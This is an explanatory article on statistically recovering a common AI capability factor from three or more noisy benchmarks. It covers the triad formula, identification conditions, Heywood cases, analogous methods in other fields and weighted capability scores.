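# Recovering a Common Capability Factor from Three or More Noisy AI Benchmarks When Their Error Variances Are Unknown

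## What does it mean to recover a capability from noisy benchmarks?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among several measurements by a smaller number of quantities that are not directly observed. Psychologists developed it for mental tests in the early twentieth century, and researchers now apply it to AI benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An AI system, meaning a language model or an agent built on one, receives a score, often the percentage of correct answers. The unobserved quantity is the system's capability. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that a score on any particular mathematics benchmark matters to them only as a sign of that ability.

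A benchmark score is often a poor sign of capability. A system may have met the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the score. Kearns's remedy is to use many benchmarks, so that their separate faults partly cancel. But benchmarks rank AI systems differently, and anyone who combines them has to decide how much each should count.

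The choice of weights can change which system ranks first. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The top-ranked system changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different systems ranked first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. Some compilers set the weights by judgement. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, gives more weight to benchmarks that separate systems well, that many systems have taken and that are recent. These criteria are sensible, but none of them measures a benchmark's noise, which can account for most of a wide spread in scores.

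*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) also found that reweighting changed part of its ranking. It concludes that judgements of capability nearly always depend on a value choice about which capabilities matter most. That seems right where benchmarks measure different things. If they all reflect one capability, though, part of the question of how to weight them has a factual answer, because a noisier benchmark should count for less, and how much less depends on how noisy it is. Nobody knows the noise levels beforehand, a problem that also affects single scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI fits to scores from many benchmarks. Under certain assumptions, however, the scores alone are enough to work out the noise levels.

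### The one-factor equation

The simplest statistical model of the situation has one line:

score = benchmark mean + loading × capability + error

The score of AI system i on benchmark j is xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼfᵢ + eᵢⱼ. The mean μⱼ is the average score on benchmark j. The system's capability fᵢ is the same on every benchmark, which is why statisticians call it the common factor. The loading λⱼ is how many points the score on benchmark j changes when capability rises by one unit. The error eᵢⱼ is the rest of the score. Each benchmark is an indicator of the common factor, meaning an observed score that reflects it.

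Using the equation requires four statistical terms. The variance of a benchmark's scores measures their spread, and is the average of the squared differences between each AI system's score and the average score. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores. The covariance of two benchmarks is found by multiplying each system's difference from the average on one benchmark by its difference on the other, then averaging the products. It is positive when systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it has no units and lies between −1 and 1.

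If errors are unrelated to capability, the variance of a benchmark's scores splits into two parts:

variance of scores = loading² × variance of capability + error variance

Reliability is the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the common factor explains. For convenience, we standardise each benchmark's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, and give capability a variance of 1 as well. Reliability is then the squared loading, and the error variance is 1 minus the reliability. The loading also equals the benchmark's correlation with capability, as Kenny notes in *Single Latent Variable Model* (2011).

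Take three imaginary benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Benchmark | Loading | Reliability | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Even with these fairly high loadings, the benchmarks will often disagree. Suppose one AI system is one unit more capable than another and the errors follow a normal distribution. The weaker system will still score higher about 7% of the time on benchmark A, 17% on B and 24% on C. At least one of the three will rank the pair wrongly in roughly four cases out of ten. So conflicting rankings do not by themselves show that benchmarks measure different capabilities.

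Someone who has only the scores cannot see the numbers in the table, but can compute the correlations between benchmarks. Here the correlations are 0.72 for A and B, 0.63 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C, and each is the product of two loadings. Recovering the common factor means working out the loadings and error variances from these correlations, then using them to estimate each AI system's capability.

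### Where the model comes from

The idea goes back to Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Spearman calculated the correlations among boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and their ability to tell two tones apart at an English preparatory school. Classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music, and the correlations for the other measures declined in nearly the same order. A single factor would produce this pattern, since an activity with a low loading on it has low correlations with everything else. Spearman took this as evidence that one general function underlies all six measures.

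The order is not quite perfect, because mathematics correlates 0.51 with music but only 0.45 with pitch. This exception is weak evidence against the order, since the main correlation in this series came from just 22 pupils, and a correlation of 0.63 in a sample that small has a standard error of about 0.13. The places where the order holds should be treated with the same caution.

Half a century later, Anderson and Rubin's *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis* (1956) gave the method a unified mathematical treatment. Their equation allows for several factors, and with one factor it is the equation above. They also proved the result that everything here depends on. With one factor and uncorrelated errors, the variances and covariances determine the loadings (up to sign) and the error variances if and only if at least three loadings are nonzero.

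Classical test theory often worked with "parallel" tests, which have equal loadings and equal error variances, or with "tau-equivalent" tests, which have equal loadings but may differ in error variance. Jöreskog (1971), in *Statistical Analysis of Sets of Congeneric Tests*, treated both as special cases of congeneric tests, which all measure the same thing but may each have their own loading and error variance. Three parallel tests involve two unknown quantities, three tau-equivalent tests four, and three congeneric tests six. There is no reason to expect a science exam and a programming test to be equally sensitive or equally noisy, so AI benchmarks should be treated as congeneric.

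### Two things called "error"

The error term in the equation includes everything in a score that the common factor does not explain. Some of this is luck. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, which may happen to suit one AI system, and a system that produces its answers partly at random may score differently on a second run. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, describe the remainder as an error term plus the contribution of a "specific factor", an ability that only one test in the set draws on. An AI system that is unusually good at one benchmark's style of puzzle has a positive error on that benchmark every time it is run. Kenny likewise notes that the error variance is unexplained by the common factor but is not necessarily random or meaningless.

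Specific skills can be quite narrow. Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, reanalysed the scores of 649 people on four vocabulary tests, two with generous time limits and two at high speed. After allowance for measurement error, the abilities measured by the two kinds of test correlated at about 0.90. The data clearly ruled out a correlation of 1, so the time limit made a difference even though all four tests measured vocabulary. If a set of tests included only one of the high-speed tests, the effect of its time limit would be counted as part of its error variance.

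For this reason, a benchmark's error variance can't be calculated from its number of questions alone. Suppose that scores on benchmark B have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and hence a variance of 225. Its error variance is 36% of that, or 81, which makes the typical error 9 points. If B has 200 questions and an AI system has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, the variance due to chance is 0.7 × 0.3 / 200, or 10.5 in squared percentage points. Chance alone therefore produces a typical error of 3.2 points, and an error bar calculated from the number of questions would include only that part. Doubling the benchmark to 400 questions would reduce the typical error only to 8.7 points, because the variance from the skill specific to B would remain.

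One score per system on each benchmark is not enough to separate what is specific to a benchmark from chance error. Anderson and Rubin say so, and call the whole remainder error of measurement. Repeated testing can separate the two. Spearman had several examination papers in each subject, and found that two papers in the same subject correlated 0.86 on average. He used this to estimate and remove chance error, then divided what was left into common and specific parts. The ratio of common to specific was 99 to 1 for classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics, and 49 to 51 for music. For an AI benchmark, the counterpart would be a fresh set of questions of the same kind. Running the old questions again would average out randomness in the answers, but not the chance involved in which questions the benchmark contains.

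The distinction between chance and specific skill hardly matters for weighting benchmarks, since both obscure the common factor. It matters to a benchmark's designer because adding questions reduces the effect of chance but not that of specific skill.

### Identification and estimation

A benchmark's error variance can remain unknown because there is too little data or because no amount of data would determine it. Statisticians treat these as separate problems. A parameter is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the true variances and covariances of the scores. This is a question of algebra, and Koopmans and Reiersøl study it by supposing that the investigator already knows the exact distribution of the observed scores. Estimation concerns how close a finite dataset comes to the parameter's value. In the example, if the true correlation between A and B is 0.72, the correlation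 in a sample of 30 AI systems will typically miss it by about 0.09. Adding more systems would shrink that error, but it would not help determine a parameter that is not identified.

The scores do not determine the unit of capability, because doubling every loading and halving every system's capability leaves every score unchanged. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis Part Two* (University of Toronto, 2022), a set of lecture slides, shows that when at least three loadings are nonzero, the error variances, reliabilities and ratios between loadings can be identified, but the loadings and the variance of the factor cannot be identified separately. The analyst therefore fixes the unit by convention, here by giving capability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all the loadings and capabilities leaves the scores unchanged. *Tutorial for Bayesian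 Factor Models* (Dunson and Crainiceanu, 2026) fixes the sign by making the first loading positive, after which the correlations determine the signs of the others. With this convention, more capability raises the score on benchmarks where higher scores are better.

Under this convention, a capability value of 0 is the average of the AI systems in the collection, and one unit is one standard deviation among them. A system at 0 therefore has average capability for the collection rather than none. Adding a batch of much weaker systems would lower the average and increase the standard deviation, so the other systems' values would change even though the systems themselves had not. A system at the old average would move above 0, while one far above it could end up with a lower value than before.

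### What the model assumes

Koopmans and Reiersøl warn that an investigator should choose assumptions from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps for simplicity, but not because they make the desired quantity identifiable. Doing so is tempting here because the noise levels can be identified only if one accepts all of the following assumptions.

- One common factor accounts for the correlations among the benchmarks. If knowledge and reasoning vary separately from one AI system to another, a single number cannot stand for both.
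- Errors are uncorrelated with capability and with each other. Anderson and Rubin call the absence of correlation between errors crucial, because the model attributes whatever two tests share to the common factor. *BenchScope* reports that two of its six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, carry much the same information. They may both be good indicators of general capability, or they may share some narrower skill, and the correlation between them looks the same either way.
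- Scores are linear in capability: one more unit adds the same number of points to a weak system's score as to a strong one's. This cannot hold everywhere on a percentage scale. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* notes that leading systems already score close to a ceiling of about 95% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and there is little room above that.
- The AI systems form a meaningful sample. Every variance and correlation in the model is an average over some collection of systems. Anderson and Rubin distinguish the case where the factor values are random draws, so that one sample of a given size is as good as another, from the case where each individual's value is a fixed quantity and a new group is simply a different group. Psychologists can often point to a population from which their subjects came. For AI systems, which a small number of developers build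 and often derive from one another, it is much less clear what the population would be.

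## Why are three benchmarks enough, and two not?

Noise in a benchmark lowers its correlation with every other benchmark, so the correlation between two benchmarks depends on the noise in both. With only two benchmarks, we can't work out from their one correlation how much noise each contains. Three benchmarks have three correlations, which under these assumptions are enough to calculate the noise in each benchmark with a few lines of algebra.

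### The triad formula

Suppose that an AI system of capability f has these standardised scores on benchmarks 1 and 2:

x₁ = λ₁f + e₁

x₂ = λ₂f + e₂

Because the scores are standardised, the correlation r₁₂ between the two benchmarks is simply the average of x₁x₂ over all the AI systems. Multiplying out the product gives four terms:

x₁x₂ = λ₁λ₂f² + λ₁fe₂ + λ₂fe₁ + e₁e₂

The average of f² is 1, since capability has a variance of 1. The two middle terms average to zero because errors are uncorrelated with capability. The last term averages to zero because errors on different benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other. That leaves

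r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

The same argument gives r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ and r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₁₃ and dividing by r₂₃ removes every loading except that of benchmark 1:

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁²

This is the triad formula, and the squared loading it gives is the reliability of benchmark 1. The formula returns exactly the values that generated the correlations in the running example (0.72 for A and B, 0.63 for A and C, 0.56 for B and C).

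| Benchmark | Triad formula | Reliability | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.63 × 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The loadings can also be found with less algebra. B correlates 0.72 with A and 0.56 with C. The noise in B lowers both correlations by the same proportion, so even if B is inaccurate, their ratio, 9 to 7, is the ratio of A's loading to C's. The correlation between A and C, 0.63, is the product of those two loadings. The only positive numbers with that ratio and product are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for C.

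### The same result in percentage points

Analysts often keep the scores in their original units. They then fix the unit of capability by setting the loading of benchmark 1 to 1, so that one unit of capability is worth one point on that benchmark. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, a textbook chapter, solves the equations for this version. With σ₁₂ for the covariance of benchmarks 1 and 2, and σ₁₁ for the variance of benchmark 1, the solution is:

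variance of capability = σ₁₂σ₁₃ / σ₂₃

loading of benchmark 2 = σ₂₃ / σ₁₃

loading of benchmark 3 = σ₂₃ / σ₁₂

error variance of benchmark 1 = σ₁₁ − σ₁₂σ₁₃ / σ₂₃

Suppose that scores on A, B and C have standard deviations of 20, 15 and 10 percentage points. The covariances are then 216 for A and B, 126 for A and C, and 84 for B and C. Capability has a variance of 216 × 126 / 84 = 324, measured in squared points on benchmark A. The total variance of A is 400, which leaves an error variance of 76, or 19% of the total. B's loading is 84 / 126 = 2/3, so capability accounts for (2/3)² × 324 = 144 of its variance of 225, and error accounts for the remaining 81.

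As the University of Toronto lecture slides point out, 324 is the variance of capability multiplied by the squared loading of benchmark 1, so it depends on which benchmark's loading the analyst sets to 1. Setting B's loading to 1 instead would change the figure to 144 but leave every error variance and reliability the same. The slides advise giving the loading of 1 to whichever benchmark represents the factor most clearly.

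### Why two benchmarks fail

Without benchmark C, only the correlation of 0.72 between A and B remains. That correlation is the product of A's and B's loadings, and many pairs of loadings give the same product. Every row of this table fits the data perfectly.

| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
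| 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Cui, Bucur and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Bayesian Approach for Latent Variable Modeling from Mixed Data*, explain why two benchmarks are not enough by counting equations and unknowns. Two benchmarks supply three equations, one for each variance and one for the covariance. There are four unknowns, because each benchmark has a loading and an error variance. Anderson and Rubin prove that the solution is not unique by constructing the alternatives. In the example, A can have any reliability between 0.72² = 0.52 and 1, and for each value there is a reliability for B that fits exactly. Testing more AI systems would not narrow this range. B's reliability can't be below 0.52 either, but the correlation doesn't show which of the two benchmarks is noisier.

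A third benchmark adds two unknowns, its loading and its error variance, and three equations, one for its variance and one for each of its covariances with A and B. This gives six equations in six unknowns, which Cox (2024) sets out in *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors*.

### Information that makes two enough

Outside information can replace a third benchmark. *Identification* (Kenny, 2012) lists several kinds that would work, but each has a drawback.

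Assuming that A and B have equal loadings means different things on different scales, and gives different estimates. On the standardised scale, it makes both reliabilities 0.72, which is too low for A and too high for B. On the percentage scale, it means that a unit of capability adds the same number of points to both scores. The variance due to capability on each benchmark is then the covariance, 216, which leaves an error variance of 184 for A and 9 for B. The true error variances are 76 and 81, so in this example the percentage version is far worse than the standardised one.

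Two benchmarks are also enough if the error variance of one is already known. If A's error variance is 0.19, its loading is 0.9, and B's loading must be 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. But error variances are hard to find for AI benchmarks, because an analyst can calculate only the part due to chance from the number of questions. With 200 questions on B, that part is about 10.5 of an error variance of 81. An analyst who mistook it for the whole error variance would put the reliability of B at 0.95 and therefore that of A at 0.54.

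The third indicator could also be a variable other than a benchmark, such as the amount of computation used to train each AI system. Suppose computation correlates 0.6 with capability, which makes it a fairly poor indicator, and is related to scores on A and B only through capability. It will then correlate 0.54 with A and 0.48 with B, and 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 gives 0.81 for A, as before. The assumption fails if the developers who spend most on training also prepare their systems specially for benchmark B, because computation is then correlated with B's error and the answer will be wrong.

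### When three benchmarks are not enough

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution, so Anderson and Rubin also require three nonzero loadings. If C had nothing to do with capability, its correlations with A and B would both be zero, and the triad formula for A would become 0.72 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. As Cox shows, the zero correlations establish that the third loading is zero, but they leave only four equations for the five remaining unknowns.

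In practice, a loading close to zero is a more likely problem than a loading of exactly zero. If C had a loading of 0.1, its correlations would be 0.09 with A and 0.08 with B. The formula would still give 0.72 × 0.09 / 0.08 = 0.81 for A, so the reliability is still identified. But if the sample correlation between B and C were 0.05 instead of 0.08, the estimate would jump to 1.30. With the original C, an error of the same size (0.53 instead of 0.56) would raise the estimate only to 0.86. In a sample of 30 AI systems, the sampling error of a correlation near zero is typically about 0.19, so the sample correlation could easily have the wrong sign. Cox calls this weak identification and warns that it makes the usual significance tests invalid. A third benchmark is therefore useful only if it clearly reflects the same capability as the other two.

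The product of the three correlations must also be positive, because a squared loading cannot be negative. Dunson and Crainiceanu include this requirement in their "compatibility conditions." Two negative correlations can still fit a single factor. They arise, for instance, if one benchmark reports an error rate, and reversing its scale makes all three correlations positive. If exactly one correlation is negative, or all three are, no single factor with independent errors can account for the data.

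Finally, no reliability can exceed 1, because that would imply a negative error variance. Anderson and Rubin include this limit in their conditions for a one-factor model to exist. Estimates can still exceed it, a common problem known as a Heywood case.

### Heywood cases

Suppose that benchmark 1 correlates 0.9 with each of the other two, and they correlate 0.6 with each other. The triad formula gives benchmark 1 a reliability of 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.35 and an error variance of −0.35. Both values are impossible, because capability cannot explain more than 100% of a benchmark's variance. Statisticians call this a Heywood case, after a 1931 paper. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki, 2025) calls the case "ultra-Heywood" when the estimated error variance is negative, as it is here, and "exact" when it is zero.

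A complete table of scores could not produce these three correlations, because if benchmark 1 correlates 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate at least 0.62 with each other. But tables of AI benchmark scores often have gaps. An analyst who computes each correlation from whichever AI systems have both scores uses a different set of systems each time, and can get a combination that no single set could produce. Complete data can also give a reliability above 1, though a less extreme one. With 0.7 in place of 0.6, the reliability is 1.16.

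Sampling error is one cause of reliability estimates above 1. The estimated reliability of benchmark 1 exceeds 1 whenever r₁₂ × r₁₃ is greater than r₂₃. In the running example, the true values of these two quantities are 0.45 and 0.56. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate for benchmark A will still exceed 1 in about 15% of samples of 30 AI systems, and in about 2.5% of samples of 100, even though every assumption of the model holds. This is most likely to happen to the most reliable benchmark, because its true error variance is closest to zero.

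The other main cause of Heywood cases is that the statistical model is wrong, for example because errors are correlated. *Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models* (2021) shows that a larger sample makes a Heywood case less likely if the true correlations are compatible with the model, and more likely if they are not. So a Heywood case is weak evidence against the model when there are 30 AI systems, but strong evidence if it persists with several hundred.

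*Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) cites a 1967 study by Jöreskog in which Heywood cases turned up quite often across 11 datasets. Sterzinger and colleagues cite simulations in which Heywood cases also made the estimated loadings less precise and biased the factor scores (the estimates of each individual's position on the factor) upwards. Dropping the variable with the impossible estimate often moves the problem to another variable.

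The simplest remedy is to replace a negative error variance with zero. This treats that benchmark as a perfect measure of capability, so an AI system's estimated capability depends on it alone. Sterzinger and colleagues object that it also makes the estimates' statistical properties hard to evaluate. They instead subtract from the measure of fit a penalty that grows without limit as any error variance approaches zero, and they prove that the resulting estimates of error variance are always positive. The penalty's influence has to shrink as the sample grows, or it would bias the results. This seems a good remedy when the negative estimate is due to chance. But the penalised estimate is positive even when the model is wrong, so it would be wise to look at the unpenalised estimate first.

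### More benchmarks

Each further benchmark adds two unknowns, but it also adds equations for its own variance and its covariance with every benchmark already in the set. Four benchmarks give ten equations for eight unknowns, and ten benchmarks give 55 for 20. According to the University of Toronto chapter, once three benchmarks have nonzero loadings, a fourth can have a loading of zero without affecting the solution.

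A fourth benchmark gives more than one way to calculate each reliability. In the running example, a benchmark D with a loading of 0.6 would correlate 0.54 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. The reliability of A is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 using B and C, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 using B and D, and 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42 using C and D. All three equal 0.81. In a real sample they would differ somewhat, and an analyst could average them. Most software instead uses maximum likelihood, which finds the loadings and error variances that would make the observed scores most probable.

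With four or more benchmarks, each set of three that includes a given benchmark yields an estimate of its noise level. If these estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the one-factor model is wrong. Three benchmarks don't allow this check, because any three correlations that satisfy the conditions on sign and size fit the model perfectly, whether or not the benchmarks measure a common capability. Three are therefore enough to calculate the noise levels if the assumptions hold, but testing the assumptions takes at least four.

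### More than one factor

Suppose that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities with a correlation of 0.5. Benchmarks A and B reflect only reasoning, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and C and D reflect only knowledge, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6. Three benchmarks per factor would be enough, because the analyst could apply the triad formula within each group. Two per factor are enough here because the factors are correlated, so a benchmark from the other group can serve as the third. A's correlation with B is 0.72, as before. Its correlation with C is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315, and B's correlation with C is 0.28. The triad formula for A gives 0.72 × 0.315 / 0.28 = 0.81, which is the correct square of A's loading even though C measures a different ability.

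This works only because the two factors are correlated. If they were not, every correlation between benchmarks in different pairs would be zero, and the analyst would have two separate problems with two benchmarks each. The University of Toronto's *Parameter Identifiability Rules* therefore allow a factor with only two benchmarks to join a larger model if it is correlated with at least one factor already in it. Cui and colleagues advise leaving out a two-benchmark factor that is independent of all the others, or studying it separately.

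In this example, an analyst who had only A, B and C, and who believed that they shared a single factor, would get the right reliabilities for A and B but not for C. The formula would give 0.315 × 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.12 for C, whose reliability as a measure of knowledge is 0.49. The 0.12 is the share of C's variance that reasoning can explain. The "common factor" would be reasoning, because two of the three benchmarks measure it, and most of what C measures would count as noise. The analyst could not detect this from the three correlations. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are in the set.

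So far each benchmark has reflected only one factor, and the analyst has known which one. The University of Toronto slides describe the assumption that a variable depends on a single factor as "unbelievable most of the time", and it is surely unrealistic for AI benchmarks. For example, a mathematics test written in words also requires reading. The University of Toronto chapter shows that a weaker condition is usually enough. Each factor needs one benchmark that reflects it alone, and there must be at least three times as many benchmarks as factors, but the remaining benchmarks may reflect all the factors.

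Anderson and Rubin prove that without even those pure benchmarks, and with no prior knowledge of which benchmark reflects which factor, two factors require at least five benchmarks. The error variances are identified only if, whichever benchmark is removed, the rest still contain two separate pairs, and the benchmarks within each pair reflect the two factors in different proportions. Even when this condition holds, the loadings remain ambiguous because many different pairs of factors would produce the same correlations.

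### The same algebra in other fields

Like people who compare benchmarks, people who compare scales, clocks, satellites or diet questionnaires have several imperfect measurements and no perfect one to check them against. Several fields have arrived at closely related solutions, which differ mainly in what they assume about units.

In 1948, Grubbs proposed estimating the precision of an industrial measuring instrument by having a second instrument measure the same items. Two instruments are enough here because both report the same quantity in the same units. Every true gram adds one gram to the reading of both scales, so the loadings are equal. The covariance of the two sets of readings is then the variance of the true weights, and the remaining variance in each set is error. Lombard and Potgieter (2012) note in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators* that avoiding negative variance estimates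 often requires a very large sample. The model extends to any number of devices, and Vilca and Galea (2005) develop tests for comparing their quality.

Clocks also share a unit, but nobody can observe the true time, only the differences between clocks. Vernotte and Lantz (2018), in *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance*, trace the standard method to Gray and Allan in 1974. When clock A is compared with clock B, the true time cancels out, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two error variances. With three clocks there are three such sums, and the error variance of A is

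½ × [variance of (A − B) + variance of (A − C) − variance of (B − C)]

The method is called the three-cornered hat. *SimpleClock* (2026) applies it to clocks for astronomical instruments, using the Allan variance, which measures how unstable a clock's frequency is over a given interval. Because the method works by subtraction, some estimates are negative here too, and these leave gaps in the plotted curves.

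This formula fails on benchmarks, even when all scores are percentages, because a percentage point represents a different amount of capability on each one. In the running example, one unit of capability raises the score by 18 points on A, 12 on B and 7 on C, so capability does not cancel when one score is subtracted from another. With standard deviations of 20, 15 and 10 points, the formula gives error variances of 142 for A, 51 for B and 106 for C, while the true values are 76, 81 and 51. The estimate for C is larger than the entire variance of its scores, which is 100.

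Earth scientists have used both kinds of model in triple collocation, a method that compares three measurements of the same quantity at the same place and time. Stoffelen introduced it in 1998. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) uses a version in which each measurement is the true value plus an error, and the error variance of one system is the average product of its differences from the other two. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) describes a later version by McColl and colleagues, which takes one dataset as the reference and estimates an offset and a scale for each of the other two. This later version is the model of this section with the first loading set to 1, and it is the one that suits benchmarks.

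Nutrition researchers use the triad formula too, and call it the method of triads. Their three measurements are typically a questionnaire about usual diet, an interview about the past 24 hours, and a biomarker such as the level of a nutrient in the blood. These have no common unit, so the researchers work with correlations. They report the square root of the reliability, which they call a validity coefficient. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire*, a study of an Iranian cohort, reports correlations for folate of 0.45 between questionnaire and biomarker, 0.49 between questionnaire and interviews, and 0.48 between biomarker and interviews. The questionnaire's validity coefficient is the square root of 0.45 × 0.49 / 0.48, or 0.68, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.46.

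With real data, an estimated coefficient can exceed its maximum possible value of 1, which is called a Heywood case. This happened in *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, where the coefficient for vitamin B12 came out at 1.10 and the researchers set it to 1. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00. The interval summarizes what they learned better than the estimate does, and a benchmark analyst with a few dozen AI systems should expect something similar.

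Machine learning uses the same method for yes-or-no judgements. Developers often label training data with several cheap and unreliable sources, such as keyword rules, without knowing any of the right answers. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) code each label as +1 or −1 and define a source's accuracy as the average product of its label and the true label, which runs from −1 for a source that is always wrong to +1 for one that is always right. If two sources err independently given the true label, the average product of their labels is the product of their accuracies, so we can solve for the accuracies of three sources the same way we solve for three benchmarks.

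Suppose three sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whichever the true label is. Their accuracies on this scale are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products of their labels, taken in pairs, are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, the square of 0.8. This requires no assumption about linearity, because a label has only two values. Fu and colleagues must still assume that the sources are better than random on average, since three sources that were usually wrong would agree with one another as often as three that were usually right. With more than three sources, they take the mean or median of the estimates from all possible triplets.

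All these methods need independent errors, and the more careful studies choose their measurements accordingly. People who misremember their diet on a questionnaire may well misremember it in an interview too, so the third measurement is often a biomarker. *Use of the Method of Triads in the Validation of Sodium* justifies this choice on the grounds that the random errors of biomarkers are independent of those in dietary reports. The wind study compares two satellite products with weather balloons and leaves out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 agrees closely with the balloons, but this is not evidence of accuracy because ERA5 uses data from the balloons and from one of the satellite products. According to the clock study, its three clocks may share errors, which only a comparison with an outside reference could reveal.

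## How precisely does this recover each AI system's capability?

The triad formula gives the typical size of the error on benchmark A, but not the error in any one AI system's score. Each system in the running example has three scores but four unknown quantities: its capability and its error on each of the three benchmarks. So even an analyst who knows every loading and error variance exactly can only estimate a system's capability. In practice the loadings and error variances are estimates too, and their accuracy depends on the number of AI systems.

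### The best weighted score

Dividing a standardised score by the benchmark's loading gives the system's capability plus a rescaled error:

x / λ = f + e / λ

Each benchmark therefore provides its own estimate of capability. The estimate's error variance is the benchmark's error variance divided by its squared loading. This gives 0.23 for A, 0.56 for B and 1.04 for C. Combining independent estimates of the same quantity gives the least error when each is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. The precisions are 4.26 for A, 1.78 for B and 0.96 for C.

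The analyst also knows something before looking at any score. Capability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among these systems, so 0 is itself an estimate, with a precision of 1. Including it gives

estimated capability = Σ (loading × score / error variance) / (1 + Σ loading² / error variance)

remaining variance = 1 / (1 + Σ loading² / error variance)

Each score's weight is thus proportional to its loading divided by its error variance. Dunson and Crainiceanu give both formulas in a matrix form that allows for several factors. Peeters (2026) notes in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that no other linear combination of the scores correlates more highly with the factor, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

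In the running example, the precisions add up to 8.00, so the remaining variance is 0.125. The weights are 0.59 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.17 for C. An AI system that scores 1.5 on A, 0.5 on B and 1.0 on C, in standard deviations above the average, has an estimated capability of 1.20, with a typical error of 0.35. If everything is normally distributed, its capability has a 95% chance of lying between 0.51 and 1.89. This range is wide, from the 69th to the 97th percentile of the collection.

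The reliability of the weighted score is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The next table compares this score with two simpler choices. The last column shows how often each would misrank two systems whose capabilities differ by one unit.

| Score | Reliability | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A alone | 0.81 | 7% |
| Plain sum of standardised scores | 0.845 | 5% |
| Weighted score | 0.875 | 3% |

Knowing the noise levels helps only modestly here. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) reports a similar gap in one of its simulation settings, with 0.800 for a plain sum and 0.818 for weighted scores. The gain is larger when benchmarks differ more. With loadings of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5, a plain sum would have a reliability of 0.70 and the weighted score 0.91.

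Averaging raw percentages is riskier than summing standardised scores, because it gives the most weight to the benchmark with the widest spread. With the standard deviations used earlier (20 points for A, 15 for B and 10 for C), the raw average still does well, with a reliability of 0.87, because A is also the least noisy. If A and C swapped standard deviations, the reliability would be 0.80, slightly worse than using A alone.

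Benchmark C adds little to the estimate's reliability, which would be 0.858 without it. C is mainly useful for estimating the noise levels in A and B, which an analyst needs to know to judge the accuracy of even a plain sum of the scores.

### Regression scores and Bartlett scores

Statisticians call the estimate above a regression score. The main alternative, which Bartlett proposed in 1937, leaves out the 1 in the denominator and so doesn't use what the analyst knew beforehand. The system in the example gets a Bartlett score of 1.37 instead of 1.20.

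*Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025) describes Bartlett scores as unbiased for an individual with any given factor value, and regression scores as biased because they shrink towards the population mean. Over many fresh draws of the errors, an AI system with a true capability of 2 would average 2 on the Bartlett score but only 1.75 on the regression score. But regression scores have a smaller average squared error over the whole collection, 0.125 against 0.143.

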